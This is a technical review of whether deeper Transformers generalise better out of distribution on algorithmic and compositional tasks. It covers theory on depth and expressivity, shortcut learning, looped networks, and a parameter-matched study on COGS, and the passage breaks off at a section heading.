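# Does Adding Layers Help Transformers Generalise Out of Distribution on Algorithmic Tasks?

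## The question, and the ways a network can fail

The Transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models, represents a sequence of tokens (words, digits or other symbols) as vectors and passes them through a stack of layers. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it reproduces the answers in a set of examples. Researchers have long asked whether a Transformer with more layers, given the same examples and training budget, does better on problems that differ systematically from those examples. They mostly study this on algorithmic tasks, such as adding numbers or following paths through a graph, because a known procedure gives the right answer for every input. Knowing the procedure, they can also ask whether a network with a better score has learned the underlying rule or something else that happens to agree with the rule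 on more of the test.

### Layers, steps and kinds of test

Each layer works in two stages. First, its attention heads bring information to each position in the sequence from other positions. A head compares the vector at one position with the vectors at the others, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one (an operation called softmax), and returns a weighted average. Then a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. In the standard design, each stage adds its result to the vector it received.

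Network depth is the number of layers that a Transformer applies one after another, and width is the size of each layer, for instance the length of its vectors. In *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers*, Ouellette, Pfister and Jud (2023) explained that depth might matter for algorithms because a network with N layers can apply at most N attention-and-feed-forward operations in sequence to any token. This limit applies to a network that answers in a single pass. A model that writes out intermediate steps runs another pass for every token it writes, but most experiments on depth use small networks that do not do this.

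Problem depth is the number of dependent steps an instance needs. Checking whether a five-edge path joins two points in a graph takes five hops, whatever network is used. The number of layers need not equal the number of steps. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that each added layer triples the distance a simplified Transformer can cover, so two layers reach nine hops.

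Test examples are in-distribution if they come from the same process as the training examples. For instance, a network trained on strings of up to 20 symbols might be tested on new strings of up to 20 symbols. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set differs systematically from the training data, for example by containing only strings of 21 to 40 symbols. Length generalisation is success on strings longer than those in training. Compositional generalisation is success on new combinations of familiar parts, as when a network trained on "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" correctly carries out "jump twice".

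### What a fixed budget holds fixed

"The same training budget" can mean equal training steps (updates of the weights), equal numbers of tokens, equal arithmetic operations or equal hours on the same hardware. The choice can decide the outcome. If an 8-layer network and a 40-layer network of the same width train for equal steps on equal batches, they process the same tokens, but the deeper one performs about five times as much arithmetic in its layers. With equal arithmetic, the deeper network gets only about a fifth of the steps, and training may stop before it has learned anything. With equal hours, it usually gets even fewer steps, because its layers have to run in sequence.

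Training networks for the same number of steps also doesn't ensure that their data is equally varied. In one set of experiments in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) used the same number of steps for every run but varied the training set from 256 to 65,536 examples, so the networks with fewer examples saw each one more often.

Adding layers at fixed width also adds weights, and the 40-layer network has about five times as many in its layers as the shallower one. If it scores better, the extra weights may be the reason. A parameter-matched comparison rules this out by making the deeper network narrower, but the narrowing could itself hurt performance. A looped Transformer applies the same layer or block repeatedly, which adds depth without adding weights, though each repetition still requires computation.

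### One bad score, several causes

Suppose a network is trained to classify strings of 0s and 1s by whether the number of 1s is even, a task known as parity. The training strings have up to 20 symbols, and the network does badly on strings of 21 to 40 symbols.

Perhaps no setting of the network's weights computes parity on those strings. This is a capacity-limited failure, and if the network has too few layers, the obvious remedy is to add more. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga proved in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) that the minimum depth at which a Transformer can compute parity at every length is two layers.

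A network can also lack capacity for reasons other than depth. Ouellette and colleagues trained a one-layer network to count the cells of each colour in small grids, and it got only about 32% of 6×6 grids right, even though it had trained on that size. The same layer without softmax and without layer normalisation (a step that rescales the vectors) scored 100% on these and on grids of up to 100×100. They attribute the difference to softmax weights summing to one, which makes an average over five blue cells look the same as an average over fifty. A failed training run cannot prove that no suitable weights exist, but a later result is consistent with their explanation. Altabaa and colleagues found that ordinary softmax Transformers do learn to judge whether 1s outnumber 0s, including on longer strings, a task that requires only the proportion of 1s.

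The other possibility is that suitable weights exist but training did not reach them. Training can, for example, get stuck, in which case the network does badly even on the strings it trained on. Altabaa and colleagues saw this on parity, and took it as a sign of an obstacle in training rather than a limit on what the network can express. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, had already offered a reason. Flipping any single symbol flips the answer to a parity question, and they proved that when weights compute such a sensitive function on long inputs, a tiny change to them produces a very different function. This makes such weights hard to reach by small adjustments.

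Extra layers change the course of training and might make it easier or harder, but Hahn and Rofin's result gives no reason to expect them to help here. The number of layers affects their lower bound on brittleness only through a correction term, which is tiny when the vectors are long. The bound concerns the limit of very long inputs, so it has little bearing on strings of 20 symbols. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) contains a broader negative result on learning a randomly chosen parity function without supervision of the intermediate steps. It applies to any model trainable by gradients, whatever its depth.

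A network can also fit the training data perfectly by learning a shortcut. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a shortcut as a simpler rule that agrees with the intended one on all the training data. Its smallest example is recognising a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. If no training string has more than four symbols, a list containing only 01 and 0011 gives every answer correctly but fails on every longer string of this form. In the parity example, the network might count the 1s and look up the answer in a table that runs from 0 to 20, which works for every training string but has no entry for 21.

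Networks can also learn other partial solutions to parity. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023), feed-forward networks without attention learned less of the full parity function and more of the terms that depend on only a few symbols as their training strings got shorter.

Extra layers may allow a network to implement the underlying rule, but it can still implement the shortcut, and both fit the training examples. More varied data might separate them, though parity seems to require a lot of it. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) derives an upper bound on the number of training strings needed for length generalisation. The bound grows exponentially with a size parameter for a family of parity tasks, but only polynomially for related counting and majority tasks. Because these are upper bounds, the parity tasks may need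 fewer strings.

### The parity example in practice

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), in *ALTA*, ran almost exactly the experiment described above. They trained Transformers on strings of up to 20 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 40. There were eight networks, one for each combination of depth (8 or 40 layers), weight sharing between layers (with or without) and two ways of encoding position. All eight trained for 50,000 steps and scored 100% on lengths up to 20.

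On longer strings, the 8-layer networks that encoded relative positions scored 60% and 65%, while the 40-layer ones scored 55% and 54%. With absolute positions, every network scored at chance, between 49% and 52%. So the extra layers did not help, even though training all the networks for the same number of steps favoured the deeper ones.

The networks are unlikely to have failed for lack of capacity. Shaw and colleagues had also written a program that works through the string one symbol per layer and translated it directly into weights. A network with shared weights and 40 layers could in principle have learned that procedure and applied it to strings of up to 40 symbols. The trained networks' behaviour looked much more like that of the lookup table. They handled some longer strings, but only those with no more 1s than the training strings contained. Once the count went somewhat past 20,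 the networks with relative positions gave the same answer to every string with a given number of 1s, and that answer was right for some counts and wrong for others. Accuracy on strings with more than 20 ones was between 48% and 52% in all eight cases.

The table needs more separate rules than the step-by-step procedure (31 versus 7 in the authors' programming language) but far fewer layers. This one comparison suggests that training tends towards solutions that use few layers. If so, a deeper network may not use its extra layers.

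Limited capacity can also lead a network to learn a shortcut. Ye and colleagues trained two-layer Transformers to say which points in random 20-node graphs are connected. On new graphs of the same kind, the networks were almost perfect by exact match, which counts a graph only if every pair of points is right. On graphs made of two separate chains they scored nearly zero, although the longest path had nine hops, which two layers can handle. Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to training graphs with paths longer than nine hops. The network cannot follow such a path, so it lowers its error by guessing from how many neighbours each point has. When the researchers removed those graphs from the training data, a network of the same size succeeded on the chains.

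Ye and colleagues tried adding layers, which brings the long paths within capacity, but the networks still failed. By their formula, three layers can reach 27 hops, more than any path in a 20-node graph can have, so examples beyond capacity cannot fully explain the failure. They also report that networks need training examples at the edge of their capacity to generalise to longer paths. If so, a deeper network may need harder examples than the same data contain.

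### Observations that separate the cases

Back to the invented network and its bad score on long strings. Five observations help to narrow down the cause.

A proof that suitable weights exist rules out a capacity-limited failure only if it covers the network in question, and often it doesn't quite. Earlier constructions for parity relied on features that ordinary Transformers lack, and Kozachinskiy and colleagues needed four layers instead of two to do without them. Such a proof also leaves open whether training will find the weights. Altabaa and colleagues tested seven theories of what Transformers can do against training results, and predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that it is easy. Impossibility proofs usually concern all input lengths at once, so a network that must fail on long enough inputs may still handle 40 symbols.

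The seed fixes a run's random initial weights and the order of its data. If one seed solves the long strings, then suitable weights exist for a network of that size and training can reach them, so the other runs of the same size failed to learn the rule. A single success doesn't show how a typical run will do. Altabaa and colleagues count a task as solved at a given length if any one of five seeds passes, which is a fair test of whether a network can solve it but can overstate how likely a run is to succeed. Five failures don't show that the task is unsolvable at that size, because if one seed in twenty succeeds, all five will fail about 77% of the time.

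If a 4-layer network solves the task and an 8-layer network of the same width does not, lack of capacity cannot be the cause, because the extra layers could add zero to the vectors they receive and leave the solution intact. This argument does not hold when the networks have the same number of parameters, because the deeper one is then narrower and may lack capacity it needs. The comparison also does not show whether the deeper network got stuck in training or learned a shortcut. Telling these apart requires checking its score on the training data.

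A network's errors may be concentrated on one type of item, which an average of 60% on long strings would not reveal. Sorting the errors by the number of 1s exposed the pattern in Shaw and colleagues' networks. Such a pattern is evidence for a particular shortcut but not proof, because different procedures can make the same errors. Capacity limits also concentrate errors. In Ye and colleagues' simplified Transformers, accuracy was above 99% for pairs of points within reach and unreliable for pairs beyond it. If capacity sets the boundary between reliable and unreliable items, adding layers should shift it. If a shortcut sets it, changing the training data should.

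A shortcut can survive a mild shift from the training data and fail under a larger one. Yang and colleagues trained six-layer models to evaluate nested expressions by writing out their steps. The standard version got 99.6% right when the written-out computation was just below the training limit on length. It scored 79% on computations up to a quarter longer than the limit, 24.5% on those between a quarter and a half longer, and 14.2% on those between one and a half times and twice the limit. A test that stopped at a quarter over the limit would have made the model look much better. Each time a model succeeds further from its training data, a shortcut becomes less plausible, though no finite test can rule out one that fails later. Failure far from the training data is harder to interpret, because it can come from a shortcut, exhausted capacity, or position codes that were never trained. A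 network with absolute position codes that was trained on inputs of up to 20 symbols has learned nothing about position 21, and adding layers will not change that.

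## What theory says more layers can and cannot do

A Transformer that answers in a single pass can perform only one sequential step per layer, however long its input, because no position can use a result that another position is computing in the same layer. If each result depends on the one before it, the network needs one layer per result unless it can compute the answer in fewer sequential steps.

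Algorithmic tasks can often be solved in fewer sequential steps than the obvious procedure takes. For parity, the obvious procedure flips a bit at every 1, but attention can take in all the 1s at once, so two layers can be enough at every length. Complexity theory partly explains which tasks have no such shortcut. A Transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those solvable by circuits with a fixed number of stages whose gates can count how many of their inputs are on. Graph connectivity and some problems of tracking a state through a long series of updates probably lie outside TC⁰, but these results rest on standard conjectures that nobody has proved.

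### Depth that grows with the logarithm of the input

One task starts with a list of instructions, each of which rearranges a row of five objects. The goal is to find the single rearrangement, or permutation, that has the same effect as the whole list. The order of the instructions matters, so counting how often each one occurs is not enough.

Composing eight permutations one at a time takes seven compositions in sequence, since each needs the result of the one before. But composition is associative, so the grouping makes no difference as long as the order stays the same. A network can therefore compose the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all in one round. That leaves four permutations, a second round leaves two, and a third leaves one. The network still performs seven compositions, but in three rounds. Each doubling of the list adds one round.

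*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that Transformers can recognise every regular language using a number of layers that grows logarithmically with string length. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check by reading once from left to right. Each symbol maps the machine's old state to a new one, and the network can compose these maps in pairs, as with permutations. The difficulty is that each position has to work out whether to combine anything in the current round. This requires division with remainder, which the paper shows seven layers can do for small integers. Giving every layer its own weights reduces the number of layers needed to 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 for a string of length n, where the brackets mean rounding up.

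By this count, 32 layers are enough for strings of about 64 symbols, and 80 layers are enough for about 260,000. The paper's introduction gives 107 symbols for 32 layers, which follows only if a fraction of a round counts.

The second theorem concerns graph connectivity and also works by doubling. The network records which pairs of points have a path of at most 1 step between them, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. At each doubling, it adds a pair if both points can reach some midpoint within the current limit. Each doubling takes two layers, and setting up and reading off the answer take another 18, so 32 layers can handle any graph of up to 128 points. However, for a graph of n points, the network does its intermediate work on n³ blank padding tokens appended to the input, or about two million for 128 points.

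Both constructions also assume that attention splits its weight equally among the positions with the highest score and ignores the rest, which softmax can only approximate. They require each layer to be able to select which components of a vector it reads before normalising them.

Width is a poor substitute for depth here. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth network remains within TC⁰ if its width grows only polynomially with input length, or if the number of intermediate steps it writes out grows only logarithmically. Under another standard conjecture, even logarithmic depth is not enough to evaluate an arbitrary logical circuit.

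They also trained ordinary Transformers on the permutation task, using 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 permutations of five objects. For each network size, they took the best of several seeds and recorded the longest prefix on which it was at least 95% accurate. At width 512, the depth needed for a prefix of n permutations was about 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8, close to the construction's four layers per doubling of n. At a depth of six, the prefix length grew only logarithmically with width. By the fitted lines, 24 layers of width 512 can handle about 310 permutations and six layers of width 1,024 about 30, although the two networks have roughly the same number of weights in their layers if the feed-forward part scales with width as usual. This is good evidence that Transformers can learn to use extra depth, but it doesn't show out-of-distribution generalisation, because no test sequence was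 longer than those in training.

Suppose instead that the training lists stop at eight permutations and the test lists have sixteen. The construction needs 17 layers for eight and 21 for sixteen, so a 21-layer network has room for the fourth round, but training never requires that round because three are enough for a list of eight. The training loss is the same whether the last four layers would merge the two halves of a longer list, leave it unchanged, or scramble it. In an ordinary Transformer each layer has its own weights, so learning the first three rounds does not train the later layers to perform the fourth. This is an inference from the construction, not a theorem of Merrill and Sabharwal's, but it describes the basic difficulty, which is that adding layers removes a limit on what the network can represent without training it to use those layers correctly.

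### From what a network can represent to what it learns

The best-known attempt to predict when training finds a general rule is *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023). It starts from RASP, a programming language whose basic operations mirror those of a Transformer. A RASP program can transform each position separately or gather information across positions, as attention does. It cannot loop, because a network of fixed depth cannot repeat a step an arbitrary number of times. Zhou and colleagues' restricted version, RASP-L, leaves out operations they considered hard to learn, and each line of a RASP-L program translates into at most one layer.

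*What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization* conjectures that a Transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy on its training distribution is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions. First, a single Transformer must be able to represent the rule at all lengths. Second, the rule must have a simple RASP-L program. Third, the training data must be diverse enough that no shorter program matches the rule on the training distribution but differs from it elsewhere. The conjecture is based on what the paper calls a toy model, in which Transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training set.

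One of their examples is counting aloud from one number to another. The program looks up the two endpoints, reads the latest number written, and either adds one or stops. Networks trained on counts of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect on counts of 100. These networks write one number per pass, so no single pass has to do the whole count. Across their set of tasks, networks generalised to inputs ten longer than any in training when the task had a short program, but not otherwise. They also got networks to generalise on parity and addition by changing the format of the input and the written-out steps.

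Under the conjecture, adding layers should help if the program needs more layers than the network has, but the conjecture gives no reason to expect further gains once the program fits. In the permutation task, the number of rounds grows with the input, so no fixed-depth network can represent the rule at all lengths, however many layers it has (assuming the usual complexity conjectures).

Zhou and colleagues call their conjecture phenomenological, meaning that they use it to predict behaviour and do not claim that the trained weights resemble the program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether training would find a short program. A small Transformer might find one by chance, but a large one with random initial weights would tend to mix many computations chaotically until it found one worth strengthening. If so, a short program may still be hard to learn, and a larger network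 may not make it easier.

Later work made the conjecture more rigorous by replacing RASP-L with C-RASP, a language whose programs count the earlier positions that meet a condition and compare the counts. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proved that C-RASP programs of a given depth are as expressive as Transformers of the same depth, provided the Transformers round their numbers to fixed precision everywhere except inside attention. It also proved that deeper programs are strictly more expressive. In the paper's experiments, the theory predicted how many layers a Transformer without position codes needs to generalise to longer inputs on a family of tasks with sequential dependencies. Of the theoretical results here, this one most directly supports the idea that depth helps out of distribution, because it shows that added layers can remove a capacity limit.

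### When the shortest rule is the wrong one

If training favours short rules, out-of-distribution generalisation depends on which rule is the shortest that fits the training data. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang and colleagues argue that this rule may well be a shortcut. They study an idealised learner that always picks the rule with the shortest description among those that fit the training data. If the chosen rule takes k bits to describe and fits n independent examples, then with probability 1 − δ its error rate on new examples from the same distribution is at most (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. For a 1,000-bit rule and 100,000 examples, that means under 1% error with 99% confidence.

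The guarantee depends only on the rule's length and how well it fits the examples. A 500-bit shortcut that fits the same examples has a better bound than the intended rule, and the learner will select it.

Their lookup table for short strings of 0s and 1s is one example. Another uses graphs with two marked points. Every positive training example is a single cycle with the points exactly opposite each other, and every negative example is two separate cycles with one point on each. The intended rule checks that the points are on the same cycle, half its length apart. A simpler rule, which checks only whether the points are connected, also gets every training example right, but it fails on any test graph where the points are connected but not opposite. Adding layers would leave both rules available.

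This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' claim, because their diversity condition excludes such training data. But it shows that the claim depends heavily on that condition, and that we can't tell whether the condition holds from accuracy on held-out examples from the training distribution.

Yang and colleagues tested the mechanism by planting six different shortcuts in their nested-expression task. In each case, some visible feature of the written-out computation, such as an intermediate value, matched the answer throughout training but not in the test. The models that wrote out their steps scored at least 99.7% in distribution and between 0.3% and 14.7% out of distribution. Between 70% and 99% of their out-of-distribution answers were those the planted shortcut would produce. The experiment did not vary depth.

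The argument bears on the permutation example because the length of a rule's description depends partly on how many separately stored weights the rule needs. In an ordinary Transformer, a fourth round takes extra weights, so by this measure the shortest rule for lists of up to eight stops after three rounds. In a looped network, a fourth round needs no extra weights, so the preference for short descriptions no longer counts against the longer computation. Real training may not follow this measure.

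### Solutions that get worse with depth

In the results so far, extra layers have been at worst unhelpful. *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) proves that they can do harm. It studies in-context linear regression, where each input contains example points with their values, all generated by the same hidden linear function, and the network must give the value at a new point without changing its weights. The networks are much simpler than real Transformers. They have no softmax or feed-forward stages, and their weights are restricted so that each layer performs one step of an iterative method for solving the regression.

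Depth helps in this setting, where training and test problems differ in the covariance of their points, roughly how far the points spread out in each direction. If these spreads range from α to β, a restricted network with no more than √(β/α) layers must get some problem badly wrong, and a number of layers proportional to √(β/α) is enough to solve all of them to a given accuracy. But these results again concern whether suitable weights exist, and the weights with the lowest training loss may not be suitable.

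A version with one-dimensional points shows why. Let s be the spread. The network's output starts at zero, so its initial error is the whole target value, and each layer multiplies the error by 1 − as, where a is that layer's learned weight. Suppose the training data contains as many different spreads as the network has layers. Each layer can then learn the weight 1/s for a different training spread, which reduces the error to zero on every problem with that spread, so the training loss is zero.

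If all but one of the training spreads lie between 1 and 2, the last is 20, and the test spread is 10, each layer tuned to a small spread multiplies the size of the error by at least 4, and the layer tuned to 20 halves it. The final error is at least 32 times the target value in a four-layer network and more than 8,000 times in an eight-layer network.

Theorem 6 of the paper gives the general result that, for a suitable training distribution, some weights that achieve the lowest possible training loss have an out-of-distribution loss of at least εδ′d·9^(L−1). Here L is the number of layers, d is the dimension of the points, ε is the share of test problems whose spreads fall between the small training spreads and the top of the range, and δ′ is how far below the top those spreads stay. (The proof seems to support δ′² rather than δ′, which doesn't change the growth with depth.) Because the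 loss grows so fast, ε can shrink exponentially with depth and still produce a constant average loss. Failures this rare would barely change the score on an algorithmic task graded by the share of correct answers.

The theorem does not show that adding layers on fixed data makes generalisation exponentially worse, because its training distribution has one covariance per layer and so changes as the network gets deeper. In the one-dimensional version, an eight-layer network trained on only four spreads needs just four of its layers to reach zero loss. The other four could do nothing or could magnify the error on every spread between the training ones, without changing the training loss. The training loss also did not determine what the spare layers did in the permutation example.

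For looped networks, the paper proves nearly the opposite. The result requires training data that include, for every direction, some problems with a spread near the top of the range, as the training distribution in Theorem 6 does. With enough loops and its shared weight restricted to a sensible range, the best looped network then has a small loss on any test distribution whose spread stays somewhat below the top.

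The one-dimensional version again shows why. With a single shared weight a, the error after L loops is (1 − as)^L times the target. If the training data includes a spread of 20, a weight much above 0.1 would make the error on those problems grow with every loop, so training rules it out. Any weight at or below 0.1 shrinks the error for every spread under 20, including spreads that never occurred in training. However, the error shrinks slowly when the spread is small. At a weight of 0.1, the error for a spread of 1 falls by only a tenth per loop and takes 44 loops to drop below 1% of the target. Accordingly, the paper's looped construction for these restricted networks needs a number of loops proportional to β/α, while the number of separate layers needed is proportional only to the square root of β/α. In the paper's small experiments, trained looped networks also performed better than ordinary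 ones when the test covariances moved away from those in training.

### What each kind of theorem can establish

An impossibility proof covers every setting of the weights, so it applies to any trained network that fits its assumptions. But the results about TC⁰, like most such proofs, do not give a length at which a 24-layer network must start to fail on lists of permutations.

Constructions such as Merrill and Sabharwal's show only what a Transformer can express, and they are a poor guide to what it will learn in training. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points to a set of algorithmic tasks that all lie within TC⁰ and that Transformers can in principle express. Length generalisation still varied widely across these tasks, and the variation corresponded to whether a task has a program in a version of C-RASP with position information. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for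 Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) likewise reports that the standard circuit classes predict length generalisation badly and that C-RASP predicts it much better.

The C-RASP guarantees come closest to a theory of learning, but they concern an idealised learner. As *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains, they describe a sequence of Transformers trained on longer and longer inputs that settles on a single algorithm in the limit. They don't specify how long the training inputs have to be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that for Transformers with two or more layers, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length in general. For a narrower class, equivalent to Transformers with fixed-precision arithmetic, it gives a computable but exponential bound. So a researcher who trains an eight-layer network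 on strings of up to 20 symbols usually cannot learn from the theory whether 20 was enough.

Theorem 6 concerns the lowest loss over the entire training distribution. It shows that a perfect in-distribution score, even with unlimited data, does not guarantee success on a shifted test. One counterexample is enough to prove this, but it does not establish how often trained networks fail this way. That depends on which of the many zero-loss parameter settings gradient descent reaches from a random start, which the theorem does not address.

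## Experiments that add layers while holding size constant

*The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues, 2023) is the main parameter-matched study of depth and compositional generalisation. It covers 26 networks with 1 to 32 layers, in three size classes of 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. Within each class, the deeper networks are narrower to keep the total the same.

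### Trading width for depth

There are several ways to make a layer narrower. Petty and colleagues left attention alone and shrank only the feed-forward network, which projects the vector at each position onto a list of d_ff numbers, transforms them, and projects the result back. If d_model is the length of the vectors and d_attn the combined size of the attention heads, their formula for the number of weights in a layer is

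M = 2·d_model·d_ff + 4·d_model·d_attn

The first term counts the two feed-forward projections and the second counts the four matrices that attention uses. The weights that turn tokens into vectors and back add to the total, but their number doesn't depend on depth. So the total stays the same if the number of layers times M stays the same. Since 2·d_model is constant within a class, we can divide by it, which leaves the condition that the number of layers times (d_ff + 2·d_attn) must not change.

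For a 6-layer network with d_model = d_attn = 512 and d_ff = 2,048, the product is 6 × (2,048 + 1,024) = 18,432. Keeping it constant with 12 layers leaves 1,536 per layer. Attention still takes 1,024 of that, so d_ff falls to 512, a quarter of its original size. With 18 layers, attention would take all of the 1,024 available per layer, and d_ff would be zero.

(The feed-forward sizes that the paper lists for its networks actually fit a count of three feed-forward matrices per layer, not two. With three, d_ff in the example would fall to 683.)

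Once d_ff drops below d_model, the first projection has to map some different vectors to the same numbers, and the feed-forward network cannot respond to the differences between them. The layer still passes the original vector on, but it can compute less from it. Petty and colleagues report that language-modelling perplexity starts to worsen at this point. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the network is choosing between, so lower is better. The threshold is approximate. In the largest class, perplexity was already slightly worse at 32 layers than at 24, although d_ff was 1,770 and d_model was 1,024. Their analysis of the weights offers a partial explanation, since the feed-forward matrices of deeper networks used their dimensions less evenly, even when d_ff was still well above d_model.

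### Four tasks

Petty and colleagues pretrained each network on C4, a large collection of web text, for one million steps, or about 131 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned it for 10,000 steps on each of four tasks and measured exact-match accuracy on an out-of-distribution split.

Kim and Linzen (2020) designed one of the tasks, COGS, to test compositional generalisation. The network has to translate an English sentence into a logical formula. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the formula represents a hedgehog, a cake and an eating event, with numbered variables to show who ate what. COGS-vf is a version without the numbered variables. In GeoQuery, the network writes database queries that answer questions about US geography. In English passivization, the network turns active sentences into passive ones, and the test is meant to catch networks that rely on word position instead of grammar.

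Each of these tasks has exact rules, though none is algorithmic in the narrow sense. The networks generate their answers token by token, without intermediate reasoning, so the limit of one sequential step per layer applies to each output token, not to the whole answer.

### Large gains from the first few layers

The table shows the results for the 134M class. Scores on the four tasks are percentages, and each row comes from a single run.

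| Layers | Feed-forward size | Perplexity | COGS | COGS-vf | GeoQuery | Passivization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 36,000 | 33.6 | 19.4 | 26.3 | 72.5 | 0.0 |
| 2 | about 17,000 | 22.3 | 65.5 | 83.0 | 81.4 | 29.9 |
| 4 | 8,193 | 19.4 | 71.1 | 83.6 | 78.2 | 59.3 |
| 6 | 5,121 | 18.7 | 74.3 | 83.2 | 80.0 | 49.4 |
| 8 | 3,584 | 18.3 | 72.9 | 83.7 | 73.6 | 91.9 |
| 12 | 2,048 | 18.1 | 73.0 | 84.7 | 82.9 | 87.1 |
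| 16 | 1,280 | 18.2 | 75.0 | 83.8 | 81.1 | 93.2 |
| 21 | 731 | 18.3 | 75.1 | 84.8 | 80.0 | 88.1 |
| 26 | 393 | 18.6 | 75.4 | 84.1 | 82.1 | 98.4 |
| 32 | 128 | 19.2 | 75.7 | 84.0 | 78.9 | 94.8 |

A second layer more than triples the COGS score, but the gains shrink quickly after that. Petty and colleagues report that accuracy levels off at 4–6 layers for COGS and 2–4 for COGS-vf and GeoQuery, in all three size classes. COGS accuracy still rises slightly beyond that point, for example from 75.1% at 6 layers to 78.8% at 32 in the 374M class.

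In the 134M class, perplexity is best at 12 layers, but COGS accuracy is highest at 32, where the feed-forward network is only 128 wide. Narrowing the network this much harmed language modelling without visibly lowering COGS accuracy.

The results for passivization were different. One-layer networks scored zero in every size class, and the best network in the table, with 26 layers, scored 98.4%, but accuracy did not rise steadily with depth. In the 374M class, the 4-layer network scored 89.8%, the 6-layer network 18.8% and the 8-layer network 84.3%. The 6-layer network probably did not lack capacity, because a 5-layer network from the 41M class scored 89.9% with shorter vectors and a far smaller feed-forward network. More likely, suitable weights existed but training did not reach them in that run.

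### Which cases improve

The COGS score is an average over 21 types of test example, with 1,000 examples of each. Eighteen types are lexical, meaning that the sentence structure is familiar but a word appears in a place where it never occurred in training. For instance, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training ("A hedgehog ate the cake") but as an object in the test ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). The other three types are structural, meaning that the structure itself is new. One of them uses phrases such as "on the plate" to modify subjects ("The cake on the table burned"), when in training they modify only objects ("Noah ate the cake on the plate"). The other two nest clauses or phrases more deeply than in training.

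Petty and colleagues scored lexical and structural generalisation separately on both COGS and COGS-vf. Lexical accuracy rose with depth, but structural accuracy stayed very low at every depth, even in the largest networks.

This is hard to see in the average. A network that gets every lexical example right and every structural one wrong scores 18/21, or 85.7%, and so appears to have learned most of the task. The COGS-vf scores level off just below that, at 83–85%. The plateau may only mean that the networks already got most of the easy lexical cases right and had barely begun to improve on the hard structural ones. On COGS, if the networks get every structural case wrong, the rise in average accuracy from 65.5% at 2 layers to 75.7% at 32 means that lexical accuracy rose from about 76% to 88%.

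*Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) describes the lexical cases as "smart template filling", which seems a fair description of what the extra layers improved. Later work on model shape, such as *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026), cites Petty and colleagues for the diminishing returns to depth. The structural failures matter more for judging whether deeper networks learn the underlying rule.

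The reason for those failures is less clear. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) concluded that structural generalisation needs architectures with built-in knowledge of sentence structure, but *ReCOGS* (2023) showed that much of the trouble with nested clauses comes from length. COGS trains on nesting depths of 0 to 2 and tests on 3 to 12, and deeper nesting makes sentences longer. Because COGS numbers its variables by word position, the test answers also contain numbers that the network has never had to write. When the researchers dealt with the length problem, their models handled new nesting depths very well. Kim and Linzen's original error analysis also supports this explanation, since the network stopped writing too early in 90.3% of its errors on deeper nesting.

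This explanation covers two of the three structural types, though not quite completely, since Petty and colleagues' networks also failed on COGS-vf, which has no variable numbers. It doesn't obviously cover the third type, modified subjects. The training examples fit both a rule that lets a phrase modify any noun and a rule that lets it modify only objects, and adding layers doesn't determine which one a network learns.

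Algorithmic tests can mislead in a similar way. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small networks to carry out sequences of string operations and tested them on sequences absent from the training set. Some of these new sequences have the same effect as training sequences. For example, sorting a string then keeping only its vowels gives the same result as keeping the vowels then sorting them. Networks that answered without intermediate steps did well when the test contained such equivalents, but their accuracy fell to near zero when the researchers removed them. Most of the networks had 3 layers. The researchers report similar trends with 12 layers, but those networks also had more attention heads, so the comparison is not parameter-matched.

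### Is it depth, or just better training?

Deeper networks in the study also had lower perplexity after pretraining and lower loss on the fine-tuning data. Either difference could explain their better COGS scores even if depth had no direct effect on generalisation. Petty and colleagues ran a control for each.

For the first, they noted a shallow network's perplexity at the end of pretraining, then fine-tuned each deeper network from the saved version that had the same perplexity. For the 2-layer network in the 134M class, that perplexity was 22.3. The deeper networks still generalised better on COGS, up to about six layers, so their advantage does not come entirely from being better language models, at least as measured by perplexity. Networks with the same perplexity may still have learned different things about English, some more useful for COGS than others.

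As a second control, Petty and colleagues compared networks at the point in fine-tuning when each had a loss of 0.0002 on in-distribution COGS examples. The deeper networks again scored higher out of distribution, which rules out the explanation that they had merely fitted the fine-tuning task more closely. The result also suggests that depth affects which solution a network reaches.

Neither control changes the conclusions about lexical and structural generalisation. They show that depth affects the average score even after accounting for these two measures of training success, but that score mostly reflects lexical generalisation.

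### What equal size leaves unequal

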